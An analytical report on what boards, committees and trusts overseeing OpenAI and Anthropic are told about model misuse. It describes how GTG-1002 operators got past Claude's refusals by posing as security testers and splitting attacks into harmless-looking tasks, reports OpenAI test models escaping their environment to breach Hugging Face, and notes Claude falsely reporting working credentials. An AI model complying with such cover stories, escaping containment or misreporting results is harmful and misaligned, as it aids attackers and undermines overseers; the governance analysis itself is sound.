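# What the boards of frontier AI developers are told about misuse of their models

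## Misuse findings and the bodies that oversee AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some people use these models to break into computer networks, run scams or spread propaganda, and the developers employ staff to find and block them. Those staff work for executives, who answer to a board of directors. A nonprofit foundation oversees the board of OpenAI's commercial company. Anthropic has a trust that can choose most of its directors. Developers have published a good deal about the misuse they find, but much less about what their directors are told about it.

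A misuse finding is a developer's conclusion, from evidence gathered after release, that someone used or tried to use its model to cause harm. Results of testing before release do not count, because the developer's own staff or hired experts play the attacker in those tests. An alarm from an automated filter is not enough by itself, because a security professional testing an employer's network may set off the same alarm as a criminal. The alarm becomes a finding only if the developer concludes that the user was trying to cause harm.

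### How a finding arises

Developers detect much of the misuse with classifiers, programs that screen users' prompts and the model's answers and flag what looks harmful. Staff can then review the flagged activity and ban the account if it breaks the developer's rules. Banning an account does not establish who was behind it or whether the same people have others, so a threat intelligence team investigates malicious users and links accounts to campaigns or groups.

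Other findings start with a tip. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which describes the company's safety practices, lists an address where users can report safety problems, a disclosure form for security flaws and a programme that pays outside researchers for finding weaknesses in its classifiers. Employees have an emergency alert system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of the company's services.

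*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published by Anthropic, analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than these, but the analysis includes only those with enough detail to study. The company summarised each account's activity and gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the actor's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 the help that the model and its interface could give, and up to 30 the actual or potential harm. The scores therefore depend on several judgements, including Claude's grading of the actors' technical skill.

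Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, illicitly using one model's output to train another). The cases include a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Anthropic chose the cases it considered most notable and novel and says they are not typical, so anyone who relied on the published reports would learn little about ordinary misuse.

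### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic labels each group it tracks GTG, for Generative Threat Group, followed by a number. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by GTG-1002, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

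The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having its Claude model write and run software, and connected it to ordinary open-source hacking programs. Humans picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning a network to attacking it. Claude scanned the networks, wrote the attack code, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators had to check its results because it reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

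Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of request. The operators got round the training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive testing, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The activity was eventually detected because it was sustained.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. Anthropic announced the attack publicly on 13 November, about seven weeks after the investigation ended. The next day it corrected the announcement's claim that the attack involved thousands of requests per second; it involved thousands in total, often several per second.

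Almost everything known about the case comes from the company. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, identifies the culprit a little more cautiously, as "a likely China nexus espionage actor". In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, published by the news site Semafor, Jones (2025) argued that the disclosure also served as advertising. That is some reason to read the company's superlatives with care, but it does not apply to the account of how the operators got past the safeguards, which is unflattering to the product.

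Neither the announcement nor the full report mentions Anthropic's board, and there appears to be no public record of when the directors learned of the campaign. They may have been told on the first day or found out only from the November announcement. The lack of information is weak evidence either way, since companies seldom publish what they tell their directors.

### Misuse and agent incidents

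Misuse requires a user who intends harm, whereas in an agent incident an AI system causes harm or takes unauthorised action that no user asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI described this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. To the victim, such a break-in can look much like the work of GTG-1002. But for a board, misuse raises the question of whether a product's safeguards hold against its customers, while an agent incident raises the question of whether the company controls its own systems.

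Agent incidents are relevant to misuse reporting only where they show how information moves up through a company. The Hugging Face incident shows that one part of a company can have a warning for weeks before the company acts on it. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and that OpenAI later conceded that early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that by late July, after the breach, a spokesperson was telling reporters that the company's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review.

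### Boards, committees, trusts and parents

Management means the chief executive and the executives below, who run the company and prepare what the board reads. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees management. In an ordinary company, directors focus mainly on the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form lets directors also pursue a stated public mission and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, treats balancing these interests as a requirement. The victims of a hacker who uses Claude would plausibly be among the people affected.

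Most directors of a large company have other work and meet only at intervals. They do not read account logs or sit in on investigations. What they know comes largely from papers and presentations prepared by management, the people they oversee, so they depend on management's candor. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, but exactly what happened is still disputed.

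A board committee is a group of directors assigned a defined part of the board's oversight. Its members can spend more time on a subject than the full board can, the board can pick them for relevant experience, and staff know where to take serious matters. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Unless a committee has its own staff or the right to question employees directly, its members still rely on the same papers from management as the full board, though they can read them more closely.

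Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees the company indirectly, through its board. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven, by Stokel-Walker's count), and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the result. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company added the trust because the law permits the directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. A trustee would therefore use a misuse finding to judge the directors. If the directors have handled the matter badly, the trustees' main remedy is to replace them, which is slow and poorly suited to a live attack.

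OpenAI's commercial company has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about a quarter of its shares and can appoint and remove all its directors. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation is an organisation with its own board and a charitable purpose. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* noted that before the company's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Many of the foundation's directors now also sit on the commercial board, Stokel-Walker reports. This lets information reach the foundation more directly, but it also means that the foundation relies partly on members of the company's own board to oversee the company.

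### Why directors need the findings

Before a release, the developer estimates what harm the model could do and which safeguards will keep that harm within acceptable limits. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough. It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for leaving such decisions to the board. At both companies, the directors oversee a judgement based on forecasts, and misuse findings show how accurate those forecasts are when people try to defeat the safeguards.

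In the GTG-1002 case, the attackers used a cover story to get past the model's trained refusals. They were detected, but only after several intrusions had succeeded. If management had assured a director that the model would refuse to help hackers, the director would have had good reason to go back and ask what that assurance was based on. Findings can also support an earlier judgement. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and that safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work. This is encouraging, but it covers only what the company was able to detect.

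Directors arguably don't need to see most misuse findings. No board could usefully read about several hundred banned accounts a year, and most of them require no action beyond the ban. Directors should see the findings that contradict what management told them earlier or that require a decision only they can make, but the person who selects those findings usually works for management.

### Where reporting can fail

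Reporting to directors can fail in its content, through filtering, in its timing or in the directors' comprehension.

A board may not learn about misuse if the reports it receives cover other subjects. Anthropic sends its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust Risk Reports, which are periodic written assessments of catastrophic risk from its models. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes the reports as covering threat models, the measures against those threats and the overall level of risk, but does not mention individual cases of misuse. A large fraud might never qualify as catastrophic, even if it revealed a lot about a weak safeguard.

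Filtering is the loss or reshaping of information as each level of a company decides what to pass upward, and it can happen without anyone lying. An investigator might write that a state-backed group fooled the model with a simple cover story and broke into several organisations before the company detected it. Someone two levels up might then write that the company had detected and disrupted a sophisticated operation. Both accounts would be accurate, but only the first would lead a director to ask about the safeguards.

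The Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so an investigation as short as the one into GTG-1002 could begin and end between two of them. How soon directors hear about a finding depends on the cadence, or how often a body receives routine reports, and on whether the company has an escalation trigger, a rule that sends a finding upward at once.

Even a full and prompt report is of little use to a director who cannot interpret it. Guru and colleagues found that the share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of their study year, but they note that better detection may explain part of the rise. A director who saw only the two percentages could not tell how much of the increase was real. Technique counts can also understate a threat. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many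 as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than some low-risk ones. It stood out because its operators had Claude chain the techniques together with little human help, so a director who saw only the counts would have had no reason to single it out.

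## What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives

The OpenAI directors with the most direct responsibility for safety sit on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its remit covers both organisations, and it can stop the company from releasing a model. There is a fair amount of public evidence about that power but much less about what the committee is told about misuse, for which the main evidence is one phrase in a 2024 blog post.

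### From an advisory panel to an independent committee

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, less than ten days after dissolving a team that worked on AI safety. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that four directors would sit on the committee: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Bret Taylor, the board's chairman; Adam D'Angelo; and Nicole Seligman. They could only make recommendations. Their first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes for 90 days and then report to the full board.

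Altman's membership made the committee a weak check on management, since he ran the company whose safeguards it was reviewing. An employee reporting an embarrassing finding to the committee would have been reporting it to the chief executive too.

Altman left the committee in September 2024, after the review, and OpenAI made it independent of management. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, alongside Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, interpreted the change as a response to worries about conflicts of interest. The committee also gained the power to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

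### What OpenAI promised to report

OpenAI described the new arrangement in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The post contains little about misuse, but it lists what the directors would receive.

| What OpenAI promised | Who receives it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings from company leadership on safety evaluations | The committee | For major model releases |
| Reports on technical assessments of current and future models | The committee and the full board | "Regular" |
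| "Reports of ongoing post-release monitoring" | The committee and the full board | Not stated |
| Contact with representatives of the safety and security teams | The committee | "Regular" |
| Briefings on safety and security matters | The full board | "Periodic" |

Most of what the committee receives informs release decisions. Only the monitoring reports clearly cover what happens after the public starts using the model, so they are the most likely to contain findings about misuse.

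The phrase "post-release monitoring" could cover such findings, but a report could fit that description without including any. A developer monitors a released model for many reasons, such as to learn how often it gives wrong answers or how many prompts its classifiers flag. A monitoring report might tell the committee that the classifiers had blocked slightly more hacking requests than in the previous quarter, but not that one group had been getting past them for weeks. The post does not define the phrase, name the team that writes the reports or describe the kind of case they must include.

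OpenAI also set no frequency for the monitoring reports. The post uses "regular" to describe the reports on technical assessments, and it isn't clear that the word also covers the monitoring reports. Little can be inferred from the exact wording of a blog post, and "ongoing" monitoring presumably produces more than one report. Still, OpenAI could send the committee no monitoring reports for six months without missing any deadline in the post.

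The committee may learn more from its contact with safety and security teams than from the papers. An investigator who met the committee could explain in her own words how an attacker got round a safeguard and answer members' questions. But OpenAI has not said who chooses the representatives, whether they include anyone from the threat intelligence team, or whether executives sit in on the meetings.

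Kolter evidently considers misuse part of the committee's work. In an Associated Press interview with O'Brien (2025), *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, he said the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including whether models make malicious users much more capable of designing bioweapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The published interview doesn't cover whether the committee receives misuse findings, which would show if anyone is actually using the models in this way.

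### The attorneys general's conditions

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, and both officials have a legal role in protecting the public's interest in such organisations. OpenAI had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it dropped that idea after the two officials intervened. They then allowed a revised plan, with conditions.

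Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced her conditions in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). California Attorney General Rob Bonta put his in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (2025). Their conditions concerning the SSC are nearly the same.

The SSC remains a committee of the foundation and oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require the company to take mitigation measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. If a model passed every test but still turned out to help criminals, the committee could act on the evidence of misuse without first showing that the tests were wrong.

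The committee's power over a model already in use is less clear. "Halting the release" most naturally describes a decision made before launch. But deployment continues after launch, so the committee could probably respond to a misuse finding by demanding mitigation measures, such as stricter classifiers or identity checks for some users. Whether it could have the model withdrawn may depend on a contract that the California memorandum requires between the foundation and the company. The contract is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but it isn't public.

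Another condition requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This condition can affect how the directors respond to misuse only if someone tells them about it. If they learned that scammers were abusing a profitable product, for example, they could not count lost revenue against a remedy that would drive away paying customers.

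The conditions give the committee's chair a right to information. The chair must sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything that the company's board regularly receives, plus any other information on safety and security that goes to it. When O'Brien interviewed Kolter, the other three members of the committee sat on the company's board, so they would have seen its papers anyway.

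This clause guards against a danger in the new structure, that management might brief the company's directors fully and give the foundation's committee less information. But it entitles the chair only to what the company's directors get. If management decides that a misuse finding isn't worth the directors' time, the clause gives him no right to see it. None of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs requires OpenAI to report misuse to the SSC or any other body.

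The committee could also try to get the information through a services agreement that the memorandum provides for. Under that agreement, the company must give the foundation reasonable access to its staff free of charge, and the foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. If someone on the committee suspected that there was something to ask about, the foundation could therefore request time with the company's threat investigators on the committee's behalf, and management would find it hard to refuse.

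Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They also made those powers harder to take away. OpenAI could rewrite its 2024 blog post at any time, but the memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, and the foundation must notify the California attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. The promise of monitoring reports may not have the same protection. The memorandum preserves the authorities that the nonprofit's board gave the committee in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, the day before the blog post. That consent may include a right to such reports, but OpenAI has not published it.

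### How the committee has used its powers

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He said more in May 2026, when he testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, its requests for more information or data before its final review had also delayed the model. He also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

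This is probably the best public evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings, since a panel that approved whatever management proposed would have little reason to keep asking for more data. But the account comes from Kolter, the committee's own chair, and he did not say which models were late or why. Misuse of an earlier model may have caused one of the delays. All the episodes he described, however, took place before a release, when management needed the committee's approval and members could wait until they were satisfied. Once a model is on sale, management no longer needs that approval, and the committee may not know that there is any more data to ask for.

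### The route through the Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The April 2025 version appears to be still in force. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would update the framework, but no revised version appears among the posts from early October to early November 2026 in its *Safety* listing. In September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before training runs continue.

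Under the 2025 version, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model. According to Not For Private Gain, the group determines the threat models (the ways someone could cause serious harm with the model), whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Leadership then decides on the release and briefs the SSC on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee carries out its own review and can ask for more evidence or delay the launch.

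A finding made after release could enter this process when the Safety Advisory Group considers threat models or safeguards. For example, if OpenAI's investigators discovered hackers using the same methods as GTG-1002, the discovery might show that the company had planned for the wrong kind of attacker, or that a safeguard it had judged sufficient was not. The group could then ask for a stronger safeguard on the next model, and the SSC might learn of the hackers from that model's release papers. By then the case could be months old, and it might be mentioned in only one line of a long document about something else.

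Many findings might not enter the process for approving releases. In describing the framework's most severe risk level, Not For Private Gain names three fields: biology and chemistry, cyber operations, and AI research. A network of fake dating profiles or a propaganda campaign falls outside all three, however many people it harms. The SSC's remit is wider, so such cases could still reach it through the monitoring reports, but the approval process gives management little reason to raise them.

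The framework is also out of date. It predates the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain points out that it doesn't reflect the split between the foundation and the company or the SSC's power to require mitigation measures. OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and with SB 53, a California law on the safety of the most capable models. The company faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this framework. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI, calls it a "watered-down version" of the older one and says it omits, among other things, the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for threat models and safeguards. A company may reasonably promise less in a document that regulators can enforce. But if the coalition is right about the omission, OpenAI's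 commitments under the California law leave out the stage at which a misuse finding would most naturally enter the process.

OpenAI also tells the public about some of the misuse it finds. In October 2026, for example, it published a report on disrupting what it called AI-enabled "false front" operations. Such reports show that the company has findings it could take to the committee, but not whether or when it did so. A director can read a published report, but by then the company has usually finished with the case and decided how to describe it.

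### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board rather than a member. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on aligning AI systems with human intentions. He also works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI.

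The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year from the restructuring to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the foundation's board. Shortly before the appointment, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not yet named one. Christiano appears to meet the condition. But the foundation's announcement does not specify what an observer receives, and the California memorandum gives its information rights only to the chair. If Christiano sees the same papers as Kolter, he does so under terms that OpenAI has not published.

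In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was joining because of the risk that people permanently lose control of advanced AI, which he put at 15 per cent over the next three years. The statement doesn't discuss misuse. A director who thinks loss of control is this likely should give it most of his attention. But the committee's time is limited, and in the summer of 2026 it was already overseeing the review of the Hugging Face incident. Ordinary fraud and hacking by customers could easily become a lower priority.

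The committee could cover more ground if it had its own staff. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. It also quotes testimony from Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have been giving a considered view of the committee. The company may also have lent the SSC staff without announcing it. If it hasn't, the members have nobody to go through the monitoring reports for them and notice what is missing.

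### What is documented and what remains private

The committee's power to stop a release is well documented, because OpenAI accepted it in a signed agreement with a state official. The evidence that the committee has used that power is sworn testimony. The evidence that it receives monitoring reports is weaker. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would receive them, but nobody outside the company appears to have publicly confirmed that any report has arrived, or that any included a finding about misuse. The members have probably heard something about misuse, given Kolter's interest in the subject and the company's own publications, but it is unknown how much they have heard, how soon or from whom.

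A share prospectus might have filled some of the gap. Anthropic's is public, but InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed a draft confidentially in June 2026, and no public version seems to have followed. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) urged regulators to delay the share sale until OpenAI disclosed more about the risks in its governance. It noted that the foundation has sole authority over the company's "safety and security decisions" and that the company's articles of incorporation do not define the term. The definition could affect what the committee is entitled to know. If the company treated a large fraud as a matter for its commercial or legal staff, it might conclude that the SSC's approval right did not apply and that Kolter was not entitled to any special briefing the company's directors received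 on the case.

OpenAI must also publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. It had not produced the first report by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover in it how the SSC learned of safety and security incidents and when the committee had used its authority. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to cover either point.

A lawsuit may reveal more about what the SSC receives. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the foundation as defendants. The case concerns an agent incident rather than misuse, but if it goes ahead, the state's lawyers will have good reason to request the papers that management sent to the SSC before the attack. Those papers could show what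 kind of information the committee ordinarily received.

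## What Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about the documents its directors receive. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, sets out what management must send to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest of several revisions since 2023.

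| What Anthropic promises | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The Risk Report, management's decision and internal feedback | The board and the LTBT | "Promptly" after management approves the report |
| Briefings on plans and developments related to Risk Reports | The LTBT | "Regularly" |
| Updates on reports of possible breaches of the policy | The board | Every quarter |
| Notice of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk | The board | "Promptly" |
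| The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving safeguards | The board and the LTBT | Not stated |

Under the policy, the directors are told about a misuse finding only if someone includes it in one of these documents, all of which are written for other purposes.

### How a Risk Report reaches the directors

A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic offers to the public and some that it uses only internally. The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for their views.

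The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They then send the board and the LTBT their decision, the report and the internal feedback.

Directors and trustees therefore normally hear about a decision after management has made it. The board could still overrule the chief executive, but the model might be on sale by then. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee reviews major models before release, and it could insist on more data because management was waiting for its approval. The Risk Report procedure doesn't usually give Anthropic's directors that leverage.

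The internal feedback is probably the best protection against management filtering what the board sees. Suppose an engineer comments that the draft overstates how well a classifier blocks requests about bioweapons. If management keeps the wording, the directors can read the objection alongside it and ask who was right. Comments from outsiders go to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the policy doesn't require either of them to pass the comments on.

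Many employees can also check the report. Anthropic gives the complete text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular security clearance. An employee who knew about a serious failure could notice if the report left it out. Before July 2026, the policy promised the complete text to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group because it considered some of the information too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

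Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model or concludes that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both triggers depend on what a model can do, so neither would apply if hackers found a way around the safeguards on a model that had been on sale for months.

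The directors had a different role in earlier versions of the policy. When Anthropic rewrote it in October 2024, the company said its tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Version 2.0 introduced Capability Reports, on how close a model was to a dangerous threshold, and Safeguards Reports, on whether its protections were good enough. The board and the LTBT were apparently supposed to receive both before a release.

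In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced reports on single launches with Risk Reports, which cover risk across all the company's deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). These give directors a broader view but may reach them well after a particular model has gone on sale.

### When the board and the trust must approve

Management may sometimes argue that releasing a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic calls this argument a marginal risk analysis. If it "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

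A misuse finding could lead to such a vote. Suppose Anthropic discovered that people with modest scientific training were getting help with a dangerous pathogen despite its classifiers, while a competitor offered the same help without classifiers. Management might argue that withdrawing Claude would make nobody safer. If management judged the risk from the whole industry to be high, its report would have to compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what the company had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The directors and trustees would then have to accept or reject the argument.

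However, management decides whether to make that argument. If it concluded that the classifiers still kept the risk low, it could approve the report itself without having to mention competitors.

The policy also leaves unclear how much the marginal risk argument must matter before approval is required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research organisation's analysis of the February version, describes approval as required when a decision is "partly based" on marginal risk. The current wording, "major role", is narrower, and the policy doesn't specify who judges how large the role is. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that investors ask who ensures that management gets these approvals before proceeding. He also asks how the company would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust.

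### Outside review of Risk Reports

Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the LTBT has been able to request an outside review of a whole Risk Report or of particular sections, with the results either public or private. Anthropic must get the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, but only has to consult the board.

A review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. GovAI calls "highly capable" a very high bar. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Until Anthropic concludes that a model qualifies, a review will happen only if the trust requests one or the company volunteers.

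The reviewers must understand how safety tests can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. The company sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It can withhold text from them only for legal reasons. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because this kind of review has no well-established organisations or procedures.

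The reviewers consider, among other things, whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, which could help the trustees learn about misuse. If a report claimed that the safeguards worked well but cited only tests by Anthropic's staff, a good reviewer might point out that it needed evidence from real users, and the trustees could then ask for that evidence.

But the reviewers get the Risk Report and perhaps answers to their questions. The policy gives them no right to see the threat intelligence team's case files. If Anthropic left a hacking campaign out of the report, the reviewers might never find out.

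### Reports of noncompliance

The board also receives information that starts with employees. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they prefer, to either the Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who doesn't work under that officer. Anthropic expanded the reporting channels in February 2026 and added a way for staff to make informal inquiries about possible breaches. The company must investigate each report promptly, correct any breach it confirms and record its findings. It also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation.

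Each quarter, management updates the board on these reports, including those it couldn't substantiate. If management confirms a breach and decides that it involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. Management makes both judgements, so directors would learn of a complaint it wrongly rejected only in the next quarterly update, when they could ask why it was rejected. The policy doesn't require management to give the LTBT either the updates or the prompt notices.

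If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct, at least one director must receive it. The officer approves release decisions, interprets the policy and handles complaints about breaches of it, so without this rule an accused officer might control the case. No matching rule covers the chief executive, even though he shares the final decision on every Risk Report.

This channel usually doesn't cover misuse, because a customer who breaks Anthropic's rules doesn't put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. The GTG-1002 espionage group tricked Claude into helping with its attacks, but Anthropic's staff may have followed the policy throughout.

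An investigator could use the channel if a case of misuse showed that Anthropic had broken a promise. Suppose a Risk Report said that a bioweapons classifier screened all traffic, and an investigator found that it had been off for weeks. Anthropic must either keep to the practices it describes in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy changes. If management was doing neither, the investigator could report a possible breach. She would find it harder to use the channel to argue that a working classifier was too weak, because the policy leaves that judgement to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

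About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The check doesn't cover whether the procedures led to good decisions, so Anthropic could pass even if a Risk Report had badly overestimated how effective a safeguard was.

### Whether misuse findings have a required place

The policy covers only catastrophic risk, which keeps most misuse out of Risk Reports. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Most fraud is far less severe. Anthropic addresses such harms through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society, neither of which includes the policy's duty to inform the board.

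Only four of the severe threats must appear in every Risk Report. Two are help with producing existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons and help with developing new ones. The others are sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research in sensitive fields. Cyberattacks by users aren't a separate category. Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum score on its cyber risk scale, but the policy wouldn't automatically require a Risk Report to mention a similar group.

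For each model, the report must contain test results and, "as appropriate", other evidence that Anthropic considered when assessing the risk. A misuse finding would count as other evidence. Management should include such a finding if it changed the assessment, but management decides whether including it is appropriate.

Another clause requires the report to describe the safeguards on each model and discuss how effective they are, which makes it harder to leave out the most serious findings. If investigators had caught someone repeatedly getting nerve-agent instructions past the classifiers, management could hardly discuss the classifiers honestly without mentioning it. Anthropic also promises that its reports will be "direct, candid, and informative".

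Under the policy, threat intelligence is one of the protections Anthropic has committed to maintain against chemical and biological weapons, because it helps the company judge whether users can get around the safeguards. Anthropic promises updates on these protections in its Risk Reports, but it could keep that promise by reporting that its threat intelligence team had grown or adopted better tools, without describing any cases of misuse.

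The directors have a good chance of learning from a Risk Report about a user who came close to making a biological weapon. They might learn about a major hacking campaign if management thought it relevant, but they probably wouldn't learn about an ordinary scam. These expectations are based on the minimum requirements, and an individual report can include much more.

Anthropic also considers cyber misuse outside the Risk Reports. Sharma reports that, according to the company's share prospectus, its Frontier Red Team examines every model before release for capabilities that could help cyberattackers. The company may delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use based on these assessments, which are predictions about how people might use the model rather than findings about real attackers.

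### The Safety and Risk Committee

According to Sharma's summary of the prospectus, the board's Safety and Risk Committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. That description covers misuse, since a hacker who gets past a model's safeguards is a problem for both safety and security. The committee also seems to cover more than the Risk Reports do, because a model can be unsafe without threatening a catastrophe.

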